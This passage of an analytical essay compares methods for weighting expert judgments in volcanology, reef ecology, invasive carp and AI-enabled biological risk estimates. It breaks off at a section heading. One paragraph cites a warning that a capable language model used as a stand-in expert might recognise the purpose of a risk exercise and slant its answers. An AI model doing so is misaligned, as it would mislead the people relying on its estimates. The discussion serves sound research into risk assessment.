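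Experts' answers to probability questions also depend on wording. In *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017) report an international survey of 70 scientists at volcano observatories, in which 71 per cent gave inconsistent answers within or between question formats. Weighting experts by their performance on quantities they can estimate well will not correct this kind of inconsistency.

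Volcanology is also not a completely separate test of the classical model. Aspinall and another analyst, Tim Bedford, contributed a quarter of the studies in the database that Cooke and Goossens published, so part of each body of evidence comes from the same people, with the same habits of analysis.

### The value of repeated forecasts

Montserrat's expert committee repeatedly forecast the same volcano's behavior and learned the outcomes within a year, an opportunity that most fields concerned with rare risks lack. The committee was still giving one-year outlooks in November 2022, when it thought the volcano would most likely continue in its current state, according to Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022). Repetition gives experts practice at expressing uncertainty and lets them discover when they have misunderstood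 a question. Tadini and colleagues recommend scoring experts once or twice a year while a volcano is quiet, so that the weights are ready before a crisis.

Past forecasts could also replace general-knowledge seed questions. The Montserrat team was still using its hastily written 1995 questions a decade later, although by then it had a growing number of resolved forecasts about the volcano. Weighting experts by their accuracy on those forecasts would test them on almost exactly the task they have to perform. This would require a score for yes-or-no events, such as the Brier score, and a rule for forecasts that lapse because an unexpected event changes the conditions.

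But frequent feedback covers only fairly common events. In late 1997 the Montserrat scientists also had to consider an explosive eruption about a hundred times as intense as the largest so far. They had no evidence of one that large on the island in the past 30,000 years, and many thought the volcano's magma was the wrong type, but none would call it impossible. Worldwide, about 1,500 volcanoes produce one eruption of that size every 25 years, an average of 1 in 37,500 per volcano per year. As with reactor meltdowns, that is too rare for even a century of forecasts to test the panel's estimate.

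## Evidence from ecology

Ecologists often have to advise on a reef or a fishery before anyone has good data on it, and when they combine expert judgments, they usually give every expert equal weight. But monitoring programmes measure many ecological quantities, such as the density of starfish on a reef, and regularly publish new results. Researchers can therefore ask experts for forecasts and check them within months.

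### The IDEA protocol and the four-step question

Much of this work uses the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer privately, discuss and answer again. Before the discussion, a facilitator shows the experts everyone's answers so that they can see where they differ. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* lists uses ranging from Australian biosecurity to New Zealand's seismic models.

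For an uncertain quantity, the protocol usually asks four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the range contains the truth?

Experts give a range before their best guess so that they don't anchor on the guess. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found in 2010 that experts were less overconfident when they answered this way than when they gave fixed quantiles.

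Because people choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Suppose someone's best guess is that a survey will find bleaching on 10 per cent of a reef's coral, and they are 60 per cent confident that the figure will be between 6 and 18 per cent. To get a 90 per cent range, analysts usually multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, which gives 4 to 22 per cent. This method is simple, but it may leave the range too narrow. On a bell curve, a 90 per cent range is nearly twice as wide as a 60 per cent range, while this method makes it only one and a half times as wide.

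Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, explain why ecologists usually weight experts' answers equally. Equal weights need no seed questions and work for any kind of answer, and a group of 5 to 12 people gets most of the benefit of averaging. Ecological projects also tend to have little money for more elaborate methods. But many people distrust an average that includes participants who seem to know little, and a diverse group can produce a range too wide to be useful. At the time, Hemming and colleagues knew of only two ecological applications of the classical model, both in the Great Lakes.

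Even with equal weights, the analyst must choose what to average. Ecologists who use IDEA typically average the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. This shortcut gave overconfident results in Cooke's comparison of 49 studies.

### Forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran the most detailed test of the protocol in ecology, reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. In March 2016 they asked 76 people to forecast 14 monitoring results relevant to the Great Barrier Reef. Half the questions were about physical conditions, such as the discharge of the Burdekin River, and half about living things, such as crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. Only 13 questions could be scored, because the method of recording turtle strandings changed during the study.

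The participants ranged from marine conservationists and fisheries managers to epidemiologists. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups, which worked by email. The exercise took five weeks, and 58 people completed both rounds, leaving five to nine in each group.

The groups did better than the typical individual. The study scored the error of each best guess from zero, for a perfect answer, to about 0.31. Before the discussion, the median group had an average error of 0.032 and the median individual 0.042. Afterwards the figures were 0.027 and 0.035, and six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. The median group's 80 per cent ranges contained 9 of the 13 true values before the discussion and 10 after it, which is almost perfect calibration. Averaging the answers of all 58 people gave no better results than a typical small group.

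Between the two rounds, six groups became more accurate and two less accurate. Four became better calibrated and one worse. Some individual improvements came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow at Rib Reef, apparently after confusing starfish density with the percentage of coral cover, and then lowered the estimate to 0.6. The survey found 0.14. However, every group discussed its answers, so the study cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of thinking again.

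The error score works poorly when answers differ by orders of magnitude. It rescales each question so that the lowest answer is 0 and the highest is 1, and one extreme answer therefore makes all the others look accurate. If the starfish answers ranged from 0 to 60, a guess of 1.4, ten times the true density, would have an error of only 0.009. A guess ten times too low would have an error of 0.001, although Hemming and colleagues describe the score as treating the two mistakes alike. This matters less for questions such as air temperature, but it would make the score unsuitable for yearly risks that experts estimate at anywhere from one in a million to one in ten.

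### Credentials and accuracy

Some participants in the reef study were more accurate than their groups, but their credentials would not have identified them. Accuracy had no clear relationship with age, academic title, type of employer, years of experience or having advised on the reef before. Participants also rated their own knowledge of five subjects. The correlations between these ratings and their errors ranged from −0.01 to −0.17, and none was statistically significant.

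The only strong difference was between men and women. The median woman's 80 per cent ranges contained 81 per cent of the true values, compared with 61 per cent for the median man's. Women gave somewhat wider ranges and were also slightly more accurate. Yet when participants nominated people they considered experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. The difference in performance surprised the researchers. They compared many characteristics, so it could have arisen by chance, and it would be a bad reason to weight anyone's answers.

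Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested more directly whether professional reputation predicts performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in ecology, biosecurity, medicine and related fields. Participants briefly described their careers, then rated how well they and each of the others would do on questions about the workshop's subject. Each group then answered five to ten such questions, discussed them and answered again.

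The experts agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, even though in some workshops most participants did not know each other. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and had no statistically significant correlation with it in any workshop.

Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest relationship between reputation and accuracy would be easy to miss. The six correlations, weighted by workshop size, average about 0.18 in both rounds, meaning that more highly regarded people tended to be more accurate. A correlation of that size accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so reputation was probably a weak but not useless guide.

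Burgman and colleagues also found that the group average generally did at least as well as the most highly regarded person. However, they used that person's answers from before the discussion and the group's answers from after it, which favours the group. In one workshop, the most highly regarded person still did slightly better.

These results are a good argument against choosing or weighting experts by seniority. Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing is the only way to identify the most accurate people, but they did not try weighting experts by their test results. Their workshops offer some reassurance that experts will agree to be tested, since only one of the 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their answers.

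### Reweighting the reef forecasts

The 2020 paper applied the classical model to the reef data, using the 13 scored questions as seeds. The researchers rescaled each person's range to 90 per cent and treated the best guess as a median, although participants had not been asked for one in the four-step question. Of the 58 participants, 23 (40 per cent) passed the accuracy test at the 5 per cent level, compared with 26 per cent of the experts in Cooke's 49 studies.

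Hemming and colleagues then combined each group's answers in six ways. They averaged the quantiles, pooled the distributions with equal weights, and tried four versions of performance weights. The table gives median results for the eight groups.

| | Averaged quantiles | Equally weighted pool | Optimised performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Information | 1.51 | 1.14 | 1.56 to 1.68 |
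| Accuracy times information | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| True values inside the 90 per cent ranges | 77% | 85% | 85% |

Optimised performance weights gave narrower ranges than equal weights without reducing median accuracy. But the biggest improvement came from pooling distributions instead of averaging quantiles, which nearly tripled the median combined score even with equal weights. Optimised performance weights raised the score by only about another 20 to 50 per cent. An ecologist who has been averaging quantiles could therefore get most of the benefit by switching to equal-weight pooling of distributions.

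Performance weights without a cutoff barely improved on equal weights when they used each expert's average information score. Median accuracy was the same, and information rose only from 1.14 to 1.18. In the October 2026 simulations, weights without a cutoff did better than optimised ones. A likely reason is that the simulations tested the pools on new questions, whereas the reef analysis tested them on the same questions used to set the weights.

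With optimised performance weights, some groups' best guesses were less accurate than the median individual's. This can happen even when the classical model works as designed, because the model doesn't reward accurate best guesses. It still matters to a manager who mainly wants a single number.

The classical model's accuracy score may also mislead a manager who mainly wants reliable ranges. Hemming and colleagues give the example of an expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain nine of ten true values but whose medians are always too high. The model gives this expert an accuracy score of 0.003. The low score is reasonable if the expert's whole distribution will go into a risk model, because the bias will go in with it, but less reasonable if the manager will use only the ends of the range.

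The model needs three quantiles with different values, so the researchers replaced zeros in the experts' answers with tiny positive numbers. On two questions, the true value was zero and then fell just below ranges that had originally included it. Correcting for this raised median coverage from 85 to 90 per cent for the equally weighted pool and for most of the performance-weighted pools. Averaged quantiles still covered only 76 per cent. Hemming and colleagues recommend avoiding questions about counts that are often zero.

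Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve on equal weights but are not guaranteed to, and that the main benefit of seed questions is validation. Seeds let an analyst check which way of combining the experts' answers best represents the uncertainty, even if that turns out to be equal weights. The reef data support this argument well, because the seeds showed that averaged quantiles were overconfident. However, they accept that they did not test the performance weights on held-back seeds, so the comparison with equal weights is less reliable.

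Validation also takes effort. Although the Great Barrier Reef is heavily monitored, the researchers found it hard to write questions about future events whose answers they could check within three to six months. Questions about existing data are easier to write, but experts working remotely may find the answers, as happened in another of Hemming's studies.

### Weights and discussion in geopolitical forecasts

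A larger test of the IDEA protocol used questions about world politics instead of ecology. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analysed four years of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. In all, 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, answered at least one of 155 questions. For each question, they estimated the probability of an event, such as Turkey releasing the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan by a certain date.

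From the third year, the researchers put the previous year's most accurate forecasters in a separate group without telling them. This group did better than the others, though not by a statistically significant margin. Its members were chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, so the comparison is an out-of-sample test of selecting people by their record.

There is less evidence on weighting. Only one year, 2013–14, had enough data to calculate weights with the classical model's version for discrete events, and the researchers calculated them for a group of top forecasters. Performance weights improved the group's Brier score slightly, but the difference was not significant and the test was in-sample. Weighting also had less room to improve the score than it would on an ordinary panel, because selection had already removed the weaker forecasters.

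Most participants who changed their answers after discussion became more accurate, and people who posted more comments and shared or viewed more sources had better Brier scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion helps. It may, but well-informed or hard-working forecasters probably also comment more, and there was no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion in between.

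People also became more confident after the discussion, but among those who had answered at least 20 questions, confidence was not clearly related to accuracy.

### Asian carp in Lake Erie

A study of the Great Lakes provides stronger evidence for performance weighting. Bighead and silver carp from Asia have spread through American rivers. To keep them out of the lakes, governments have considered separating the lakes from the Mississippi basin, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to $10 billion. In *Use of structured expert judgment to forecast invasions*, Wittmann, Cooke and colleagues asked 11 fish and lake specialists what would happen if the carp became established in Lake Erie.

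The researchers interviewed each expert in person in May and June 2012, typically for about four hours. The seeds were mostly about the quantity and diet of fish in Lake Erie in 2011, data that regional agencies had not yet published. Five of the 20 answers never became available, leaving 15 seeds. Nine of the 11 experts passed the accuracy test, an unusually high proportion.

Optimisation gave one expert all the weight. The result had an accuracy score of 0.76, compared with 0.31 for equal weights, and was almost three times as informative. A second expert had a slightly higher product of accuracy and information, and Colson and Cooke list this as one of three studies in which the best single expert beat every combination they tried. Optimisation could not give the second expert all the weight because it excludes experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff, and any cutoff low enough to include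 the second expert would also have included the first.

When the researchers removed the chosen expert and recalculated the weights, the accuracy score was still 0.67, but the answers changed by about as much as the experts differed from one another. The scheme's forecasts therefore depended heavily on who was on the panel, even though its good score was robust.

*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann et al., 2014) also tested the weights on held-back seeds. It left out one expert who had skipped some questions, calculated weights from every possible set of one to six seeds, and scored the pools on the rest. Performance weighting kept its advantage on average, but the advantage was smaller than in-sample. Each test used at least nine seeds, so it penalised overconfidence more than the two-seed tests in the pooled analyses. This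 makes the result more convincing, but it comes from a single panel with many good experts, where relying on the wrong one would have done less harm than usual.

The choice of weights made a large difference to the answers to some target questions. For the peak quantity of bighead carp, the median was 8.9 tonnes per square kilometre (range 1.6 to 25.9) with performance weights and 2.5 (range almost zero to 17) with equal weights. Both methods predicted little effect on four other kinds of fish.

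A related paper, *Using Structured Expert Judgment to Assess Invasive Species Prevention* (Wittmann, Cooke and colleagues, 2014), estimated how well 17 strategies would keep the carp out of the Great Lakes. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting and equal weighting gave nearly the same medians for the most promising strategies, physical separation and electric barriers. The results differed for some other strategies. Pheromones looked promising and nets looked poor with performance weights, and the reverse was true with equal weights. For most strategies the equally weighted ranges were too wide to be of practical use. The performance-weighted ranges were narrower, but they came from one expert.

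Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that skill on the seeds may not carry over to the targets, and the way their own panel made its estimates is a reason for caution. Many of the experts based their ranges for the other fish on records going back to 1990, reasoning that the carp were unlikely to push fish stocks outside their historical limits. The same approach would work well on the seeds, which were about the lake in 2011, before any invasion. It could fail badly on the targets if the carp changed the lake in a way that had no precedent in the records, and the experts' scores on the seeds could not reveal that weakness.

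## How published estimates of AI-enabled biological risk combined their experts

No public study of AI-enabled biological risk appears to have used classical-model weights. The three main studies that estimate a yearly probability all use medians, which weight every panel member equally. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters for its 2025 study. Righetti made his own estimate in the same year and asked eleven reviewers for theirs. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about a trial that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

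| Source of estimate | Panel | Event | Yearly risk | Yearly risk in an AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | The author alone | Epidemic from an attack by one to five people | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13) |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6 experts, 5 superforecasters | The same | 0.1% (0.01 to 1) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3) |
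| Parry and colleagues | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The estimates use different AI scenarios and different events, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. In the Institute's scenario, AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In Righetti's, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to do a demanding piece of laboratory work and also helps with planning. Parry and colleagues asked people to suppose that a later trial finds that 25 per cent of beginners succeed with AI and 5 per cent without it.

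### The 2025 forecasting study

The Institute recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may well be more worried about the subject than other biologists, and equal weighting does not correct for that.

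Participants first forecast the risk for 2028 with no conditions, then forecast it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI reaches some level of capability. Several scenarios raised the experts' median by a similar amount, and the 22 superforecasters gave similar results. The experts' median was 1.25 per cent in one scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed that AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and that the law would require synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

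The Institute describes these results as the views of "the median expert", but the person in the middle can change from one question to the next. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1, 0.3 and 2 per cent, and then, in the same order, at 1.5, 0.4 and 2 per cent if AI reaches a certain capability. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. But the first expert expects a fifteenfold rise, the second a rise of a third and the third no change, so the median of their individual rises is a third. Calculating the rise for each expert first and then taking the median gives a better measure of how much experts think AI multiplies the risk.

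The Institute's chart also gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the medians. These show how much the median might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the experts are about the risk. With 46 people, a standard interval runs from about the 17th lowest answer to the 30th, so around two thirds of the answers can fall outside it. A panel twice as large would have a narrower interval even if its members knew no more about epidemics.

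### Five answers, three estimates

Taking the median is one of several ways to give experts equal weight, and the choice matters a great deal when probabilities are tiny. Suppose five experts put the yearly risk at 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent and the mean is 1.3 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is 0.24 per cent. A government that acts on any yearly risk above 1 per cent would act on the mean but not on the other two.

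The three estimates also react differently when one answer changes.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.24% |
| Highest answer rises from 5% to 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.27% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.005% to 0.00005% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.09% |
| Analyst removes the highest answer | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.11% |

If the analyst thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of an epidemic is the mean of their answers, which is 1.3 per cent. But careless answers don't cancel out in the mean. An expert who believes the risk is 0.3 per cent but writes 5 raises the mean by almost one percentage point, while writing 0.005 instead would lower it by only 0.06 points.

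The geometric mean treats an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low as equal and opposite errors. This makes sense if experts tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, but one expert's overconfidently low answer can pull the estimate down sharply.

The median protects against careless answers at both ends because it doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are. In a panel of 46, the 22 highest answers could all be ten times higher without changing the median. Using the median alone therefore loses important information if some of those 22 people have good reasons for worrying. I would be uneasy about any one of the three figures on its own, and the most useful thing a study can publish is the full set of answers.

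The choice of rule would also complicate any comparison with the classical model, which normally produces a weighted mean. If a study with performance weights arrived at 1 per cent, a reader comparing it with the Institute's 0.3 per cent could not tell whether the weights or the switch from a median to a mean had raised the figure, unless the study also reported an equally weighted mean. The weights could still change the mean a lot. Cutting the most worried expert's weight from 20 to 5 per cent, and sharing the rest equally among the other four, would lower it from 1.3 to about 0.6 per cent.

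The make-up of a panel can affect a combined estimate as much as the rule for combining the answers. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants estimated the risk of human extinction from engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median was 0.01 per cent and the biorisk experts' was 1 per cent. A median of all 80 answers, which weights each person equally, would probably have been close to the superforecasters' figure, because 73 superforecasters and only 7 biorisk experts completed the final survey. Averaging the two groups' medians, which weights each group equally, would have given about 0.5 per cent. The Institute's 2025 study reports experts and superforecasters separately, which avoids the choice between these methods.

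### Righetti's estimate and his reviewers

Righetti got his estimate by multiplying the broad factors in his chain. He chose the six expert reviewers partly because their published views differed. The Institute recommended the five superforecasters, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand. He advised both groups to spend about five hours on the task, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

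The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and gave 5 and 95 per cent quantiles for each factor. They then saw the estimate the model implied and could give a different final estimate. After reading a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, they could revise their own. One reviewer complained that the process seemed to compound errors, and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

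The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had seen those figures first. Righetti acknowledges this trade-off and points out that participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey answered without seeing his estimates. However, the two studies are not independent, because Righetti used the survey to inform some of his factors, he co-wrote the Institute's study, and his superforecasters had taken part in it. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected panels would be.

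Righetti combined the reviewers' answers by taking separate medians of their lower quantiles, middle estimates and upper quantiles. Like averaging quantiles, this can hide disagreement. Suppose three reviewers give 90 per cent ranges of 0.001 to 0.01, 0.05 to 0.5, and 1 to 10 per cent. The combined range is the middle reviewer's, 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, although the other two think the risk is almost certainly outside it. If each reviewer's distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), an equally weighted linear pool would give a range of about 0.0015 to 6.5 per cent. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave non-overlapping ranges for the same factor, so his combined ranges probably understate how much the panel disagreed.

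Even one person's estimate can change with the choice between a median and a mean. Righetti's baseline of 0.15 per cent is the median of a distribution with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If that distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is about 0.35 per cent, more than twice the headline figure. Someone with these beliefs who had to bet on an epidemic next year should use the mean, because the higher possible risks contribute more to the overall chance than the lower ones do.

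The reviewers grew less certain along the chain of factors. Their combined range spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people capable of an attack, two for the yearly risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. In the AI scenario, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the reviewers' rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These differences are small compared with the ranges around them.

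### The nearest thing to performance weighting

Parry and colleagues used track records only for comparison. They scored their 77 participants on 12 questions about the laboratory trial, using a quantile scoring rule that rewards accurate and informative answers. The top-scoring fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole panel.

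This amounts to giving 15 people equal weight and the other 62 none. Parry and colleagues call the cutoff arbitrary, although they tried others, and they did not replace the panel's answer with the smaller group's. Selecting the 15 who predicted the trial most accurately only modestly reduced disagreement about the risk of an outbreak. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent across the whole panel, a factor of 200, and from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent among the 15, a factor of more than 70.

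The 12 questions were also all about a single trial, so someone who generally expected beginners to struggle could have done well on many of them at once without necessarily being good at judging how many people would attempt an attack. The selection is a useful check on whether the result depended on the less accurate forecasters, but it is not strong evidence that 0.18 per cent is a better estimate than 0.3 per cent.

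The classical model has been used in a neighbouring subject. Cooke and colleagues list a panel of nine experts who answered ten seed questions and estimated dose-response curves (how the chance of harm rises with exposure) for bioterrorism agents. The same database includes a panel of seven experts on terrorism, who also answered ten seed questions.

These panels show that analysts can find seed questions for experts on biological weapons and on terrorism. But a dose-response curve assumes exposure, much as the nuclear panels assumed a release of radioactive material. It leaves out whether anyone will attempt an attack and how AI might change their chances of success. The panels are therefore a stronger precedent for using seed questions on some of the biological factors in a risk model than on the final probability.

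### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a non-profit, has developed a more general way to turn AI test results into risk estimates. It has applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, but intends it for biological risk too. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed at one step of an attack with help from AI. The experts saw five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, assumed it was the hardest task the AI could solve.

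Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a private estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The researchers then took the mean of the estimates. They had given the experts a success rate of 25 per cent without AI, which the experts raised to between 30 and 35 per cent for the models of the time, and to between 40 and 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

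The experts disagreed widely, and some had understood the question differently. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' answers after discussions confirmed that both had misread the question. Excluding a misread answer is reasonable, but it still gives that expert zero weight. The exclusion would be easier to defend if the analyst had set the rule in advance and checked that every expert understood the question, including those whose answers looked sensible.

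The full method, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divides a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the resulting harm. SaferAI's researchers first estimate these quantities without AI, mainly from historical frequencies and case studies, and a specialist in the field reviews their figures. A panel of experts then re-estimates most of these quantities for several levels of AI capability. The panel follows the IDEA protocol and its four-step question, and superforecasters probe the experts' reasoning. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

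SaferAI then runs a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every factor from that expert's answers. The result is an equally weighted linear pool of whole risk models. This is better than averaging each factor separately, because an expert's answers may only make sense together. Suppose one expert gives the two steps of an attack success rates of 10 and 50 per cent, and another gives them 50 and 10. Both experts' answers imply a 5 per cent chance that the attack succeeds, but averaging each step first gives 30 per cent for each step and so a 9 per cent chance overall.

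Performance weights would be easy to add to this simulation, since the analyst could pick better-calibrated experts more often. SaferAI already gives its experts simple calibration exercises, but uses them for training, not to set weights. Its three-point estimates describe uncertainty about an average value, so the method probably understates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the harm. This could matter more for epidemics than for most cyberattacks.

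SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would accept whatever numbers he was given. It asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which it had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about reviews like Righetti's, but the test involved only one person, and a falsified figure may be easier to spot than an honest estimate that is three times too high.

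### Language models as stand-in experts

Experts who understand both AI and a field such as virology are scarce, so researchers have tried using language models in their place. SaferAI used a language model to help write profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, asked a model to answer as each of them, and took the mean of the answers. In an early comparison, the simulated experts' answers resembled those of one of two human groups, but the comparison did not show which group was right.

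*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares simulated and human experts on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and always within 15 per cent. But the simulated experts varied less from one another and expressed uncertainty less consistently. As the difficulty of the tasks that AI could solve increased, the human experts' risk estimates rose steadily, while the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell.

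Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence if they all run on the same model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five experts' estimates reduces the error variance by only 8 per cent compared with using one estimate. Giving the experts different job titles and personalities may change the reasons they give without making their errors more independent.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores and descriptions. With two leading models from 2025, the typical error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other scores. But the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark,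 and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

They also repeated three studies with human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on ice sheets and sea level. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. The largest gaps were in long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain. This is discouraging for biological risk, which depends partly on an open-ended count of people who might attempt an attack. One gap in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question, and the answers agreed once it was reworded. Simulated panels could therefore help find badly worded questions before human experts spend weeks answering them.

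Language models can also answer far more seed questions than people can, which would make performance weights more reliable. Zheng and Zhang tested their Cooke-style weights on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. On the harder of two tests, the weights raised accuracy from 86.0 to 88.0 per cent for a panel of three similar models, and from 83.8 to 87.8 per cent for a more varied panel of seven. The best model in the varied panel scored 88.0 per cent alone, so most of the benefit came from reducing the influence of weaker models. None of the questions required estimating the probability of a rare event, and the answers to published seed questions may have been in a model's training data.

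Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also warn that an AI system would be helping to estimate the danger from systems like itself. A model's errors about what AI can do might then affect both the risk and the estimate of it, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust human experts more than models, even where the models forecast just as well. They favour combining the two, with people overseeing the models' estimates.

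## How forecasts about AI and biology fared when results came in

People who estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, with figures such as 0.3 per cent, also forecast how well AI would do on a virology test and how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Nobody can check whether the risk estimates are good, but results for the other two forecasts soon came in. AI scored higher on the test than the forecasters expected and helped beginners less than they expected.

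### Test scores that came early

In its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Most participants expected this after 2030. Within months of the survey, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists. AI had probably also reached another of the study's thresholds, strong performance on long written questions.

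Scores have kept rising since then. Developers publish their test results for a new model in a document called a system card. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 57 per cent on the virology test in April 2026, compared with 22 per cent for experts.

The median expert had put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. That capability arrived early, so the higher estimate should then have applied. But after o3's result, Parry and colleagues asked a different panel about a slightly broader event, and the median was again 0.3 per cent.

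The two panels may simply have disagreed. Or experts asked to imagine an AI that matches top virologists on a test may have pictured one that also matches them in the rest of their job. The real system passed the test without having all those other skills. If the experts did imagine a more capable system, forecasts that depend on a test score will tend to exaggerate how much the risk rises when AI reaches that score.

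Forecasters had made the same mistake about AI in general. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for three AI tests and for the year AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

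### A trial with 153 beginners

The laboratory result was the opposite. Hong and colleagues describe a randomised trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but almost no other instruction. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

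The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks that together model laboratory work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so.

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that so few people completed all three tasks that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

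Finer measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of five tasks, and a larger share of the group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, the results are consistent with AI helping beginners get further into a procedure without helping many more of them finish it.

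### What the forecasters had expected

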